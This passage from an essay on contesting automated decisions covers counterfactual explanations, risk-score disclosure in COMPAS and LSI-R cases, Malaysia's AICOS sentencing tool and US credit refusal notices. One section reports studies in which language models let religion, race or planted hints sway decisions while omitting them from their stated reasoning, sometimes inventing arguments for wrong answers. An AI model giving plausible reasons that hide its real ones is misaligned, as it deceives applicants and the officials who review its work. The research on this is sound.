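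Freiesleben and colleagues show that the usual explanations can't establish any of these errors in a particular case. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it would have approved someone almost identical. If the two should get the same answer, one of the answers is wrong, but the mistake could be the other person's approval. Another popular method, LIME, estimates how each fact pushes the result up or down for people close to the applicant. It might show that asking for a bigger loan improves the chance of approval. This suggests that the model is wrong about somebody nearby, but nearly every model is wrong about somebody, and that person may not be the applicant. Both inferences also assume that the applicant's intuition is sound. A bank has good reason to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, even if they are otherwise identical.

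They identify three kinds of evidence that should carry more weight. One is proof of an error in the record that, if corrected, would have changed the result. Aisha can show that she paid off the car loan, and the system approves her when her debts are corrected to $1,600. To uphold its decision, the bank would have to argue that its own system is unreliable.

A person can also contest a decision with evidence that the model never considered. Suppose Aisha's car loan is real but ends next month, and the bank's system has no place to record that. Freiesleben and colleagues compare this to a student accused of cheating who produces handwritten notes and earlier drafts of the essay. They prove that a decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the evidence will, on average, make no more mistakes with extra facts than without them. But the bank has no model that includes the end date of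 a car loan, so nobody can calculate how much that date should count, and Aisha has to persuade a person.

The remaining kind is disagreement among equally good models. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, and a bank that repeated the process would get models that are just as accurate overall but disagree about some individuals. Suppose it trains 20 models, and 13 refuse Aisha while 7 approve her. Either the 13 or the 7 are wrong, so at least 35 percent of the models are wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues treat that figure as a lower limit on the probability that the bank's decision was mistaken, unless the bank has a reason to prefer the model it used.

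That seems too generous to Aisha. The 35 percent is the chance that a model picked at random gets her case wrong, before anyone knows what it decided. Once the bank's model has refused her, the bank can reply that most of the others would have refused her too. The split shows that her case was close, which is a good reason for a human to review it carefully but a weak reason to reverse the refusal automatically.

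Freiesleben and colleagues would give people the facts in their file, a limited number of queries, information about how much models disagree, and a chance to submit new evidence. They accept that this would cost institutions money and might expose trade secrets, but question whether an institution that can't provide these things should automate the decision at all.

Their scheme also adapts well to written drafts. A false statement in an asylum summary puts a false fact in the record, and an omission means that the draft, and perhaps the caseworker's decision, did not take some of the evidence into account. A rough test for disagreement would be to run the same file through a language model 20 times, which is far cheaper than training a new model. If an official reads one draft recommending refusal and seven of the other 19 recommend the opposite, both the official and the applicant would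 want to know.

### Whether the draft's reasons are the real ones

A written draft could have helped Aisha more than any counterfactual. If a language model had written that a $600 car payment pushed her debts to 44 percent of her income, she would have spotted the mistake from that sentence alone. But this helps only if the draft's stated reasons match the real ones.

Some of the best evidence that drafts can omit what a person needs to contest a decision comes from loan applications. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) describes two applications with identical finances that differed in one sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. The rejection treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, while the approval treated the same ratio as a concern that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed.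 Neither gave religion as a reason. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision flipped.

The rejected applicant would have read a sensible reason and might have spent the whole appeal arguing about debt. Only a comparison of the two drafts shows that something else influenced the decision, and applicants never see the second draft.

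Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on loans, hiring and university admissions. They used another model to suggest facts that might matter, then added or removed each one. They counted a fact as a hidden influence if it changed decisions but the tested model cited it in no more than 30 percent of the cases where the decision changed. The hidden influences included gender, race, fluency in English and how formally an applicant wrote, and they moved approval rates by about 1.5 to 6 percentage points. The gender effects all favored women and the race effects all favored minorities, although the way the researchers altered the files may have affected the direction. The effects are small for one applicant, but they would change thousands of decisions a year at a lender with 100,000 annual applications.

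*Thought Branches* (2025), which examines how a small model screens résumés, goes further, saying that such influences virtually never appear in a model's reasoning. That is too strong as a general rule. Arcuschin and colleagues found that Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5 percent of its responses, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1. Grok sometimes mentioned a factor only to dismiss it as irrelevant, but the factor may still have had an effect.

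Researchers can test faithfulness more directly by planting an influence and checking whether the model reports it. In 2025 Anthropic gave two models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored option A. When the hint changed the answer, the researchers checked whether the reasoning the model wrote before answering mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that included it, so a more detailed draft isn't necessarily more faithful. When Anthropic trained models in settings that rewarded following wrong hints, the models learned to follow them more than 99 percent of the time. In most of those settings, they mentioned the hint less than 2 percent of the time, and they often invented arguments for the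 wrong answer.

Later results are better but vary widely. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran a similar test on 12 models that anyone can download and run. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70 percent of them. Rates ranged from 40 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and bigger models were not reliably more faithful. DeepSeek R1 scored 75 percent, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's test. Young attributes the difference to more obvious hints, possible updates to the model and a looser definition of acknowledgment. A second method of scoring the same cases gave 83 percent overall, so none of these figures is precise.

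In Young's results, models acknowledged a hint from an illicitly obtained answer key 79 percent of the time, an expert's opinion 54 percent, and a claim that they had given the same answer before only 36 percent. A judge who asks for a draft may well reveal which way the case seems to be going, or paste in an earlier version. Such cues resemble the influences that models were most likely to leave out, so a litigant would have more reason to ask for the prompt than for a longer explanation.

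A rough keyword search found references to the hint in about 88 percent of the reasoning that models wrote before answering, but in only 29 percent of the answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. An official reads the answer, and that is also what an agency would most naturally disclose. The preliminary reasoning would often be more revealing, but several companies now show their customers only a summary of it.

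These tests are limited evidence about draft rulings. The questions were multiple-choice, most of the models date from 2025, and Anthropic points out that the tasks were easy enough for the models to answer without writing out their reasoning. On a harder task, a model might have to write out its real reasons. But *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues more generally that language models have no access to the processes that generate their output, so asking for an explanation just produces more text. Asking can even change the decision being explained.

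It is better to test the model's behavior than to ask it for reasons. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to make the smallest edit to a text that would change their own answer, then checked whether the answer changed. Larger models succeeded much more often, but Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that people should check such explanations rather than assume they are right. An agency could check a draft the same way by deleting the car loan from Aisha's file, running the model several times, and seeing whether it still recommended refusal.

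### The official's reasons

Even a faithful draft explains only what the machine did. The official may have followed it, ignored it or agreed with it for some other reason, and the official's own explanation may be incomplete.

An experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn (2016) shows how large this gap can be. They gave 31 US federal judges an appeal in a war crimes case and varied whether an earlier ruling supported the conviction and whether the defendant was sympathetic, which had no legal relevance. The sympathetic defendant regretted the violence and had worked for reconciliation afterwards, while the unsympathetic one mocked the court. Posner and Saran (2026) reanalyzed the results in *Judge AI* and estimated that judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the unsympathetic defendant's conviction. The earlier ruling had no statistically significant effect. Yet 61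 percent of the judges mentioned precedent in their written reasons, and none mentioned sympathy. Three judges reversed the conviction after giving reasons that pointed toward upholding it, though they had only an hour for the case.

Posner and Saran then gave the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. GPT-4o cited precedent in 99 percent of its explanations and largely followed it, and the defendant's character made little difference. It differed most from the judges when precedent supported convicting the sympathetic defendant. GPT-4o upheld that conviction every time, while most of the judges reversed it.

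Someone who could see a draft like GPT-4o's next to a judge's ruling would at least know that the two disagreed and could ask why. If the judge chooses the outcome first and has the machine write it up, as in Schlegel's process, the draft and the ruling will match. A judge moved by sympathy would get a well-argued text about precedent, and the reader would see no disagreement to ask about. *Silicon Formalism* (2026), a follow-up to *Judge AI*, suggests that models would be good at writing such texts because they learn from judicial opinions, where judges don't always give their real reasons.

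A ruling that matches the machine's draft is weak evidence of why the judge ruled that way, but an unexplained difference between the two is worth pursuing. The prompt may reveal more than either text because it records what the judge wanted before the machine wrote anything. But even a prompt might not have revealed the sympathy in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment, since the judges may not have noticed it themselves.

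### What affected people want

People care about the process as well as the result, but the features they value most may not be the ones that would help them find an error. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose which of two hiring systems they would prefer to be evaluated by, eight times each. The researchers randomly varied the systems' features to estimate how much each one raised the chance that someone would choose a system.

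| Feature | Increase in the chance of choosing the system, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| AI makes suggestions and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| 10% of qualified applicants wrongly rejected, instead of 30% | 28.5 |
| AI screens applicants and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| A human reviews the case again after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
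| A meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent audit for bias | 6.8 |

People valued an appeal about as much when the system wrongly rejected 10 percent of qualified applicants as when it wrongly rejected 30 percent. If they wanted appeals mainly to correct mistakes, they should have valued them more in the system that made more mistakes. Wang and colleagues think that people may value an appeal partly as a sign of respect, though they acknowledge that some may have doubted whether appeals would work in such an error-prone system. The choices were also hypothetical, and participants didn't have to give up anything for an appeal, whereas a real one takes time and often fails.

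People who prefer a human can similarly overlook whether that human is able to catch the AI's mistakes. Applicants slightly preferred a human who received the AI's suggestions to one who saw only the candidates it had let through. That preference didn't grow as the AI made more mistakes, even though only the human who received suggestions would see the people it had wrongly rejected.

Earlier experiments on lending, which Wang and colleagues summarize, had partly similar results. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Mireia Yurrita and colleagues found that people valued explanations and the ability to contest a decision, but that adding a human supervisor didn't make the process seem fairer. This may differ from the hiring study's result because the humans in that study made the decision, while a supervisor only oversees the machine. In *What's the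 Appeal?* (2022), Henrietta Lyons and colleagues found that rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of review than about who carried it out.

Perceived fairness can also mislead an agency about whether disclosure works. Wang and colleagues cite classic experiments in which people judged a procedure fairer because they had a chance to speak, even when they spoke too late to affect the decision. An agency could send out every draft with an invitation to comment, ignore the comments, and still get higher fairness ratings.

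People may also trust an official less after learning that the official used AI. *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, reports 13 experiments in which people trusted others, including professors, analysts and investment funds, less after learning that they had used AI. Trust fell further when somebody else revealed the AI use than when the users disclosed it themselves. Officials therefore have a reason to keep quiet about using AI unless they expect it to come out, in which case they are better off disclosing it. These experiments weren't about litigants or benefit claimants. Lower trust can also help when a draft contains errors, because the person reading it is more likely to check it.

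None of this establishes whether people who see a draft would challenge the decisions that are wrong. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and a fifth of each group appeals. Reviewers then read 200 appeals and can correct 20 mistakes. If drafts helped people recognize errors, half of the wrongly refused might appeal but only a tenth of the others, giving 140 appeals and 50 corrections. If drafts instead encouraged people to appeal whether or not the refusal was wrong, half of both groups might appeal, and reviewers would have to read 500 appeals to make the same 50 corrections. To find out which case is closer to the truth, an agency could send the draft to a random half of the people it refuses, count the appeals that succeed, and recheck a sample of the refusals that nobody appealed.

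## What defendants can challenge when risk scores are disclosed

Defendants who see their risk scores can often find an error but can't show that it mattered, because companies that make scoring tools may keep the weights secret.

### From answers to a score

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is the best-known American risk-scoring tool. The company Northpointe designed it to help corrections departments place, supervise and treat offenders, and judges began using it later. An assessor fills in a questionnaire from the person's criminal file and an interview. The full version has 137 questions. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's opinion in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the report has bars on a scale of one to ten for three risks: offending before trial, committing any new crime and committing a violent crime. A separate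 part of the report covers needs such as housing and drug treatment.

In its simplest form, a tool like this multiplies each answer (x) by a weight (w) and adds up the results:

raw score = (w₁ × x₁) + (w₂ × x₂) + … + (wₙ × xₙ)

The software then compares the raw score with those of a reference group. A COMPAS score of 8 means the person's raw score is roughly between the 70th and 80th percentiles of that group. Agencies usually call scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The same answers can therefore produce a different result if someone changes the weights, the reference group or the cut-offs.

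The Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R) is simpler because each of its 54 items is worth one point or zero, so the total is the number of items that count against the person. A defendant with the completed form can add up the points and see how correcting an item would change the total.

A probation officer usually attaches the result to the presentence report, the background report the judge reads before sentencing. The defendant normally sees the overall score, sometimes sees the answers, and rarely sees the weights in a commercial tool like COMPAS. The developers of the Public Safety Assessment, the tool in the Dane County trial, publish their weights, so secrecy is avoidable.

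### An opportunity to deny or explain

The constitutional principle behind these disputes comes from *Gardner v. Florida* (1977). The jury recommended life imprisonment, but the judge sentenced Gardner to death, relying partly on sections of a presentence report that the defense had never seen. The US Supreme Court set the sentence aside. The lead opinion objected that the judge had used information that Gardner "had no opportunity to deny or explain".

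Florida's rules at the time required judges to disclose the facts in a presentence report but let them withhold evaluations, according to *Defendant's Right to Disclosure of Presentence Investigation Reports in Capital Cases*, a law review comment on *Gardner*. The EU's top court later drew a similar line for the Dutch immigration memos. A risk score doesn't fit neatly on either side of that line, because it is an evaluation that software calculates from facts. *Gardner* left open whether defendants have had an opportunity to explain a number if they can see it but not how the software produced it.

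### Loomis: the answers without the weights

Prosecutors in Wisconsin said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. His COMPAS report rated him high on all three of its risk scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment.

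Loomis could see his scores and a list of 21 questions and answers, including his number of arrests (12). He couldn't see the weights, which Northpointe treated as a trade secret. He argued that this left him in Gardner's position. The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed, noting that he and the judge had the same copy of the report, and that he could check the answers and use other facts to argue that the scores were wrong.

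The court was right that the judge had no private information, which had been the problem in *Gardner*. But that helps a defendant little if neither side can explain the score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers. She also thought the court was wrong to refuse to let Northpointe file a brief.

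Loomis also argued that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor. The state said that the software scored men and women the same way and then compared each person with others of the same sex. Because the method was secret, neither side could prove its claim. The court decided that either method would be acceptable because taking account of gender made the scores more accurate, so it never had to find out which one Northpointe used.

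Loomis also had trouble showing that the scores had affected his sentence. The trial judge said afterwards that it "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this. The German judges who were swayed by a student's sentencing demand were just as sure of themselves. If courts accept a judge's assurance, a defendant who proves that a score was wrong may still get no relief.

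The court did restrict how judges use COMPAS. They can't use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the scores can't settle whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must also give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any presentence report that includes COMPAS scores must list these limits and warn the judge that:

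- Northpointe has kept the weights and the calculation secret.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares people with a national sample, and nobody had yet checked its accuracy on Wisconsin's population.
- Its designers intended it for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

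Defense lawyers can use the warnings to make arguments that don't depend on the weights. For example, Wisconsin's corrections department acknowledges that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing on supervision will get a medium or high score for violence even without a violent offense. The department also expects its staff to disagree with a tool like COMPAS in about 10 percent of cases, and a lawyer can argue that the client's case is one of these. This may persuade the judge to rely less on the score, but it doesn't show that the score was miscalculated.

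A lawyer can also use published research to challenge the tool itself. A 2007 report for California's prison system found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's inmates. In a 2010 follow-up, the general score reached 0.70, the conventional standard for accuracy, but the violence score did not. On the usual measure, 0.70 means that if one person reoffends and another doesn't, the tool gives the first a higher score about 70 percent of the time. Researchers can calculate this without knowing the tool's weights by comparing many people's scores with whether they later reoffended.

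### Walls: from a cover page to the full form

In *State v Walls* (Kansas Court of Appeals, 2017), a man had pleaded no contest to making a criminal threat. The sentencing guidelines called for probation, and his high-risk LSI-R result allowed the judge to put him under community corrections, a supervision program for higher-risk offenders, instead of ordinary court supervision.

Walls objected that he had only nonviolent misdemeanors on his record and no alcohol or drug problem. His lawyer asked for the completed form and received only the cover page, which gave scores for general areas. The lawyer then asked for the questions, the answers and the points for each one. The trial judge refused. Kansas law entitled the defense to "diagnostic reports", but the judge reasoned that only a medical professional can make a diagnosis.

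The appeals court vacated the sentence. It held that the completed LSI-R was part of the presentence report, which state law required the judge to share. It also held that withholding the form had violated Walls's right to due process, because he couldn't challenge the accuracy of information the judge had to rely on. The court ordered a new sentencing and gave Walls access to the whole assessment except proprietary material, which he hadn't requested.

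| | Loomis | Walls at his first sentencing | Walls after the appeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scores | Three overall scores | Scores for general areas | All scores |
| Questions and answers | A list of 21 | Withheld | All |
| Points for each answer | Secret | Withheld | All |
| What he could show | That an answer was wrong | That the result seemed implausible | That an answer was wrong, and how far it raised the total |

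The Kansas court could reach its result without disagreeing with the Wisconsin court, because Walls had seen less than Loomis and his score had a bigger legal role. Kansas law allowed community corrections only for people whose score was at least moderate, so the judge couldn't have said that the decision would have been the same without the score.

*Walls* may not help many defendants who want to see how COMPAS works. The Kansas court's opinion is unpublished, which limits its value as precedent. The LSI-R's scoring is also simple, so Walls could learn the effect of each answer without seeing any trade secret. In a COMPAS case, the same order might produce only the list of answers, which Loomis already had.

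### The case of Glenn Rodríguez

In 2016, the parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, an inmate at Eastern Correctional Facility in upstate New York, despite his nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. In a 2017 newspaper article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler attributed the refusal to a high COMPAS score. New York's parole commissioners must consider COMPAS scores along with a person's prison record, release plans and other factors, according to the Vera Institute of Justice's *Toward a Fairer Parole Process*.

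Rodríguez found an error in one of the answers behind his score. The assessor had recorded that he appeared to have notable disciplinary issues in prison. He could recognize the mistake without statistics because he knew his own record. But Northpointe kept the weights secret, so he couldn't show how much this answer had raised his score.

Suppose, for example, that the high-risk band started at 55 points and Rodríguez's total was 62. If the wrong answer added 10 points, correcting it would reduce his total to 52 and put him in the medium band. If it added only 3, he would have 59 points and still be high-risk. Rodríguez didn't know the answer's weight, his exact total or the cut-off, so he couldn't tell the board whether the error had changed his risk band.

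He returned to the board in 2017 with the same faulty score. He couldn't get anyone to correct it, so he had to argue that he deserved parole despite the result. The board agreed, and he left prison in May. His release doesn't show whether the error kept him in prison for an extra year. The error may have contributed to the first refusal, but parole boards consider much more than a score.

The weights would have shown how the mistake affected the score, but so would rerunning the assessment with the correct answer, as Aisha's bank could have done with her debts. Rerunning it wouldn't have required Northpointe to reveal its formula. Protecting a trade secret is a reason to withhold the weights, but it hardly justifies refusing to recalculate a score from correct facts.

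A rerun still wouldn't show whether prison discipline deserved so much weight, or whether the board would have decided differently with a lower score. To argue that the formula itself was unreasonable, a person would need to see it or have an expert test it.

Some people in New York have had more success arguing that the parole board should have followed their scores. Since 2017, state regulations have required the board, when it denies release, to identify any COMPAS scale it departs from and give an individual reason. But according to San Quentin News' *Prisons block artificial intelligence use for parole suitability*, a 2023 Vera study of 168 hearing transcripts found that most people denied parole had low COMPAS scores.

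In the New York State Board of Parole's *Administrative Appeal Decision* (2021), the board's appeals unit vacated the denial of parole to a different man, Adolfo Rodriguez, who had complained that the board ignored his COMPAS assessment or departed from it. The same year, the Supreme Court of the State of New York (2021), a trial court despite its name, ruled for another prisoner, Efrain Rodriguez. The catalogue entry for that ruling lists COMPAS as one of three issues, along with how detailed the board's reasons were and how it treated his achievements in prison, so the score may not have been decisive. Someone with a favorable score can make this kind of challenge using only the score and the board's explanation, without knowing the weights.

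A court can also let an expert see the secret material without making it public. In *Flores v. Stanford*, a case about parole for people serving life sentences for crimes they committed as children, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered Northpointe in 2021 to give the plaintiffs' expert COMPAS material under a confidentiality order. An expert's review could expose a flaw in the model, but few people facing an ordinary sentencing or parole hearing could afford that kind of litigation.

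### How often are the answers wrong?

There is little direct evidence on what defendants can challenge. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker (2020) analyzed COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. They found many people with long criminal histories and low scores, and took this as a sign that criminal justice databases often contain inconsistencies. This finding doesn't give an error rate, because they couldn't see the COMPAS formula and some of the surprising scores may have been what it was supposed to produce.

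Errors of this kind would also help the defendant, who would have no reason to report them. Showing people their answers therefore helps correct mistakes that hurt them, but it can't be relied on to make the data accurate overall. An agency that wanted both would also have to check a random sample of forms against the original records.

Even a low error rate can make at least one mistake likely on a long questionnaire. If assessors got 1 answer in 100 wrong, and the mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one mistake in the 21 answers on Loomis's list would be 1 − 0.99²¹, or about 19 percent. With 137 answers, it would be about 75 percent. Most of these mistakes might be too small to move anyone into another risk band, but a defendant who found one could not tell whether it had changed their band.

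Some answers are also easier to disprove than others. A defendant can use court records to show that a count of 12 arrests should have been 10, but would find it harder to show that an assessor misjudged their attitude in an interview. The 2007 California report found no sound evidence that different evaluators would rate the same person consistently on COMPAS, so a defendant might have a reasonable complaint about an answer without being able to prove it false.

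Rudin and her colleagues also found that COMPAS scores didn't seem to depend on age in the way Northpointe had described. A defendant who relied on the company's description to estimate how an error affected their score could therefore get it wrong. Rudin's team argued that ProPublica's analysis of racial bias in COMPAS also relied on a mistaken assumption about how the tool used age.

### Sentencing recommendations in Malaysia

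Courts in Sabah and Sarawak, two Malaysian states on Borneo, have shown defendants a machine's recommendation before sentencing them. Their tool, AICOS, recommends a punishment instead of estimating the risk of reoffending. Sarawak Information Systems, a state-owned company, built it using the two states' court records from 2014 to 2019. The courts first used it in cases of drug possession and rape.

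In January 2020 a government minister said that judges would tell both sides the result before sentencing, according to Bernama's *Artificial intelligence to be introduced in Kota Kinabalu courts* (2020). The Sun's *Sabah court uses AI to sentence drug offenders* describes how this worked at the first hearing, in February. Christopher Divingson Moinol, an unemployed 26-year-old, pleaded guilty to possessing 0.16 grams of methamphetamine. His lawyer, Hamid Ismail, asked for a good behavior bond, and the prosecution asked for prison.

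The magistrate then opened the tool on the court's computers and a large screen. She entered the weight of the drug and Moinol's previous convictions, occupation, marital status and age. The tool recommended nine months in prison. She explained that this was "based on a higher estimated probability of 52.56%". She asked Moinol whether he still wanted to plead guilty, and he did. She invited both sides to respond to the recommendation. Neither added anything to its earlier arguments, and she sentenced him to nine months.

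The parties therefore saw the inputs and the output and could respond before the magistrate decided, but they had only a few moments to work out what the output meant. Simon Siah, a lawyer in Sarawak, says in The Star's *Justice backed by AI* (2022) that the tool shows whether courts in earlier cases leaned toward prison or a fine. If 52.56 percent measured that, it showed only a slight lean toward prison, which would have helped Hamid argue for a bond. But the figure may have meant something else. Khong and Ho (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Malaysian Courts*, had to work from the judgment in a second case to suggest what the tool's "recommended percentage" was and what kind of statistical model produced it.

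That case was against Denis Modili, a 43-year-old father of seven whom Hamid also represented that day. Modili had pleaded guilty to possessing 0.01 grams, a sixteenth of the amount in Moinol's case, but the tool recommended ten months, one month more than it had for Moinol. The difference might be explained by the eight months he was already serving for another drug offense, his age, his job or something else in the data. Hamid could see both recommendations but couldn't find out which fact had raised the second.

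Hamid objected to the tool itself. Malay Mail's *In a local first, Sabah court gives out sentence assisted by AI* (2020) reports that he told the magistrate to consider only the material before the court, because the recommendation might influence her even though she could ignore it. He argued that using the tool breached the constitution's guarantees of personal liberty and equality before the law, and asked for a sentence of less than five months. According to New Straits Times' *Malaysian judiciary makes history, uses AI in sentencing* (2020), the magistrate replied that the tool would help her decide by using data based on both sides' arguments. She sentenced Modili to twelve months, two more than the tool had recommended.

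The chief judge of Sabah and Sarawak, David Wong, thought that showing defendants the likely sentence would let them make an informed decision about their plea. But Modili's case shows that a defendant who stood by a guilty plea because the screen showed ten months could still get twelve. Defendants could safely rely on the information only if the court let them withdraw the plea when the magistrate intended to impose a longer sentence than the one shown.

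Hamid appealed, and the High Court reduced the sentence without explaining why, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI in Malaysian criminal justice* (2026). The reduction therefore gives no guidance on whether the tool was constitutional. Chandran's *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* (2022) reports that the judge had followed the recommendation in the case Hamid appealed, but this doesn't match the twelve months in earlier newspaper reports.

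A later defendant, Sukerdi bin Damit, received ten months for possessing 0.07 grams and argued on appeal that the sentence the tool recommended was excessive. In 2025 the High Court in Sandakan upheld the sentence because the magistrate had applied the right principles and considered everything relevant. As in *Loomis*, the judges examined whether the human's reasoning could support the sentence, so the appeal did little to test the tool's calculation.

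Judges in the two states followed the tool's recommendation in a third of cases, according to an analysis by the Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian policy institute, that Chandran cites. In other cases, some gave lighter sentences because of mitigating facts and some gave heavier ones as a deterrent. The developer had removed race from the model to reduce bias, but the institute warned that this wouldn't make the model perfect and that five years of cases seemed a limited basis for it.

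The Sarawak Tribune (2023) reported that courts in Sabah and Sarawak were still feeding new drug possession cases into the tool in January 2023 and planned to extend it to theft from buildings that year. Courts elsewhere in Malaysia began introducing a similar system in 2021, and trials in Kuala Lumpur and Shah Alam covered about 20 types of offense. As of July 2026, the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice still lists AI sentencing among the tools Malaysian courts use, and the country has no rules specifically about AI in criminal proceedings.

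Lawyers in Sabah say courts announce when they are using the tool, but as of 2022 lawyers couldn't run it themselves. Foong Cheng Leong of Malaysia's Bar Council told The Star that the law should let lawyers and defendants use it before they go to court, so they can prepare an argument against a recommendation that doesn't suit the case. He compared stealing milk powder for a starving child with stealing a phone to sell online, a difference the tool might not account for. With that access, Hamid could have entered Modili's details, changed the drug's weight, the previous conviction and the age one at a time, and seen which accounted for the extra month.

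## What credit applicants are told and what they do with it

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons to the applicants they refuse, and those reasons often come from a computer-calculated score. This makes credit the longest-running large-scale case of affected people learning about a machine's draft. But unlike the defendants in Sabah, loan applicants see nothing until the lender has decided, and then they get a number and a few short phrases.

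### From application to refusal

When someone applies for a credit card, the lender usually buys a report on their debts and payments from one of the three big credit bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion), along with a score calculated from that report. It may feed these and the answers on the application form into its own scoring system. Once the lender has everything it normally considers, it has 30 days to notify the applicant, according to *Comment for 1002.9*, official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). If the lender rejects the application, it sends an adverse action notice, which gives the reasons or explains how to get them.

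Two laws determine what the applicant learns. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending and is carried out through rules called Regulation B. The Fair Credit Reporting Act governs credit reports.

| | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Fair Credit Reporting Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When it applies | The lender refuses credit or worsens its terms | The lender relied at least partly on a credit report |
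| What the lender must disclose | The principal reasons for the decision | Any credit score it used, the range of possible scores, the score's date and source, and usually up to four key factors that lowered it |
| What the applicant can do next | Fix a weak point before applying again, or look for signs of discrimination | Get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes in it |

The Federal Trade Commission took the view in its *Statement of General Policy or Interpretation* (1995) that credit bureaus didn't have to show people their risk scores. Congress added the score to refusal notices only after the 2008 financial crisis. The law firm Severson (2011) reproduces the Federal Reserve's rules on what lenders must include in these notices.

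The reasons for the decision and the key factors behind the score can be different. Even someone with an excellent score gets a list of key factors, because something kept the score below the maximum. If a lender refused that person for low income, the key factors might include a short credit history, and the applicant would work on the wrong problem. Lenders therefore can't satisfy the first law by sending only what the second requires.

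An applicant's rights also depend on where the lender got its information. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains how this works for rental histories. If the lender bought the history from a reporting agency, the applicant can get a copy and dispute it. If the lender found the rent payments in its own account records, it must still give the applicant its reasons, but the dispute process for credit reports doesn't cover those records.

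### How a score becomes a list of reasons

A scorecard adds up points for facts about an applicant, much as the LSI-R does for defendants. To find the reasons for a refusal, the lender looks for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short of other applicants. The industry calls the resulting phrases reason codes. Regulation B's commentary allows the lender to compare the applicant with those who only just passed or with all applicants, or to use any other method that gives much the same results. In this invented example, the pass mark is 200 and the applicant scored 180.

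| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment history | 55 | 60 | 5 | 80 | 25 |
| Share of card limits in use | 25 | 45 | 20 | 48 | 23 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 35 | 15 | 38 | 18 |
| Recent applications for credit | 30 | 32 | 2 | 36 | 6 |
| Time in current job | 50 | 30 | None | 38 | None |
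| Total | 180 | 202 | | 240 | |

Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant's biggest problems are card use and a short credit history, but compared with all applicants, the biggest is payment history. Both methods are acceptable, yet a lender that listed two reasons would mention payment history under one and leave it out under the other.

In this example, the first comparison is the better guide to what the applicant could change to be approved. The applicant needed 20 more points and would have gained exactly 20 by using as small a share of their card limits as people who just passed. But the notice wouldn't show this, because lenders don't have to disclose the points. They also don't have to explain how a factor counted against someone, so a lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short. The CFPB advises that listing more than four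 reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

The method works because each factor in a scorecard has its own points. In a more complex model, the effect of one factor can depend on the others. Suppose a model refuses anyone who uses more than 80 percent of their card limits or has less than two years of credit history. An applicant with both problems would still be refused if only one were fixed. A lender that changed one factor at a time would find that neither change affected the decision, and would have no reasons for refusal to list in the notice.

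Shapley values, a common technique for complex models, avoid this by averaging a factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be added. In this example, each factor would get half the blame. That is a fair summary of the model, but the applicant couldn't tell from it that fixing only one problem would be useless. As with counterfactuals, adding factors soon produces too many combinations to check, so software usually estimates the answer. The lender still has to choose a comparison group, and that choice can reorder the reasons, as it did in the table.

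### The 2022 and 2023 circulars

The CFPB addressed opaque credit models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022). According to Greenberg Traurig's summary, *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, lenders owe applicants specific reasons even if their model is too opaque for them to identify those reasons. In practice, this meant a lender couldn't lawfully use a model to refuse people if it couldn't explain the refusals.

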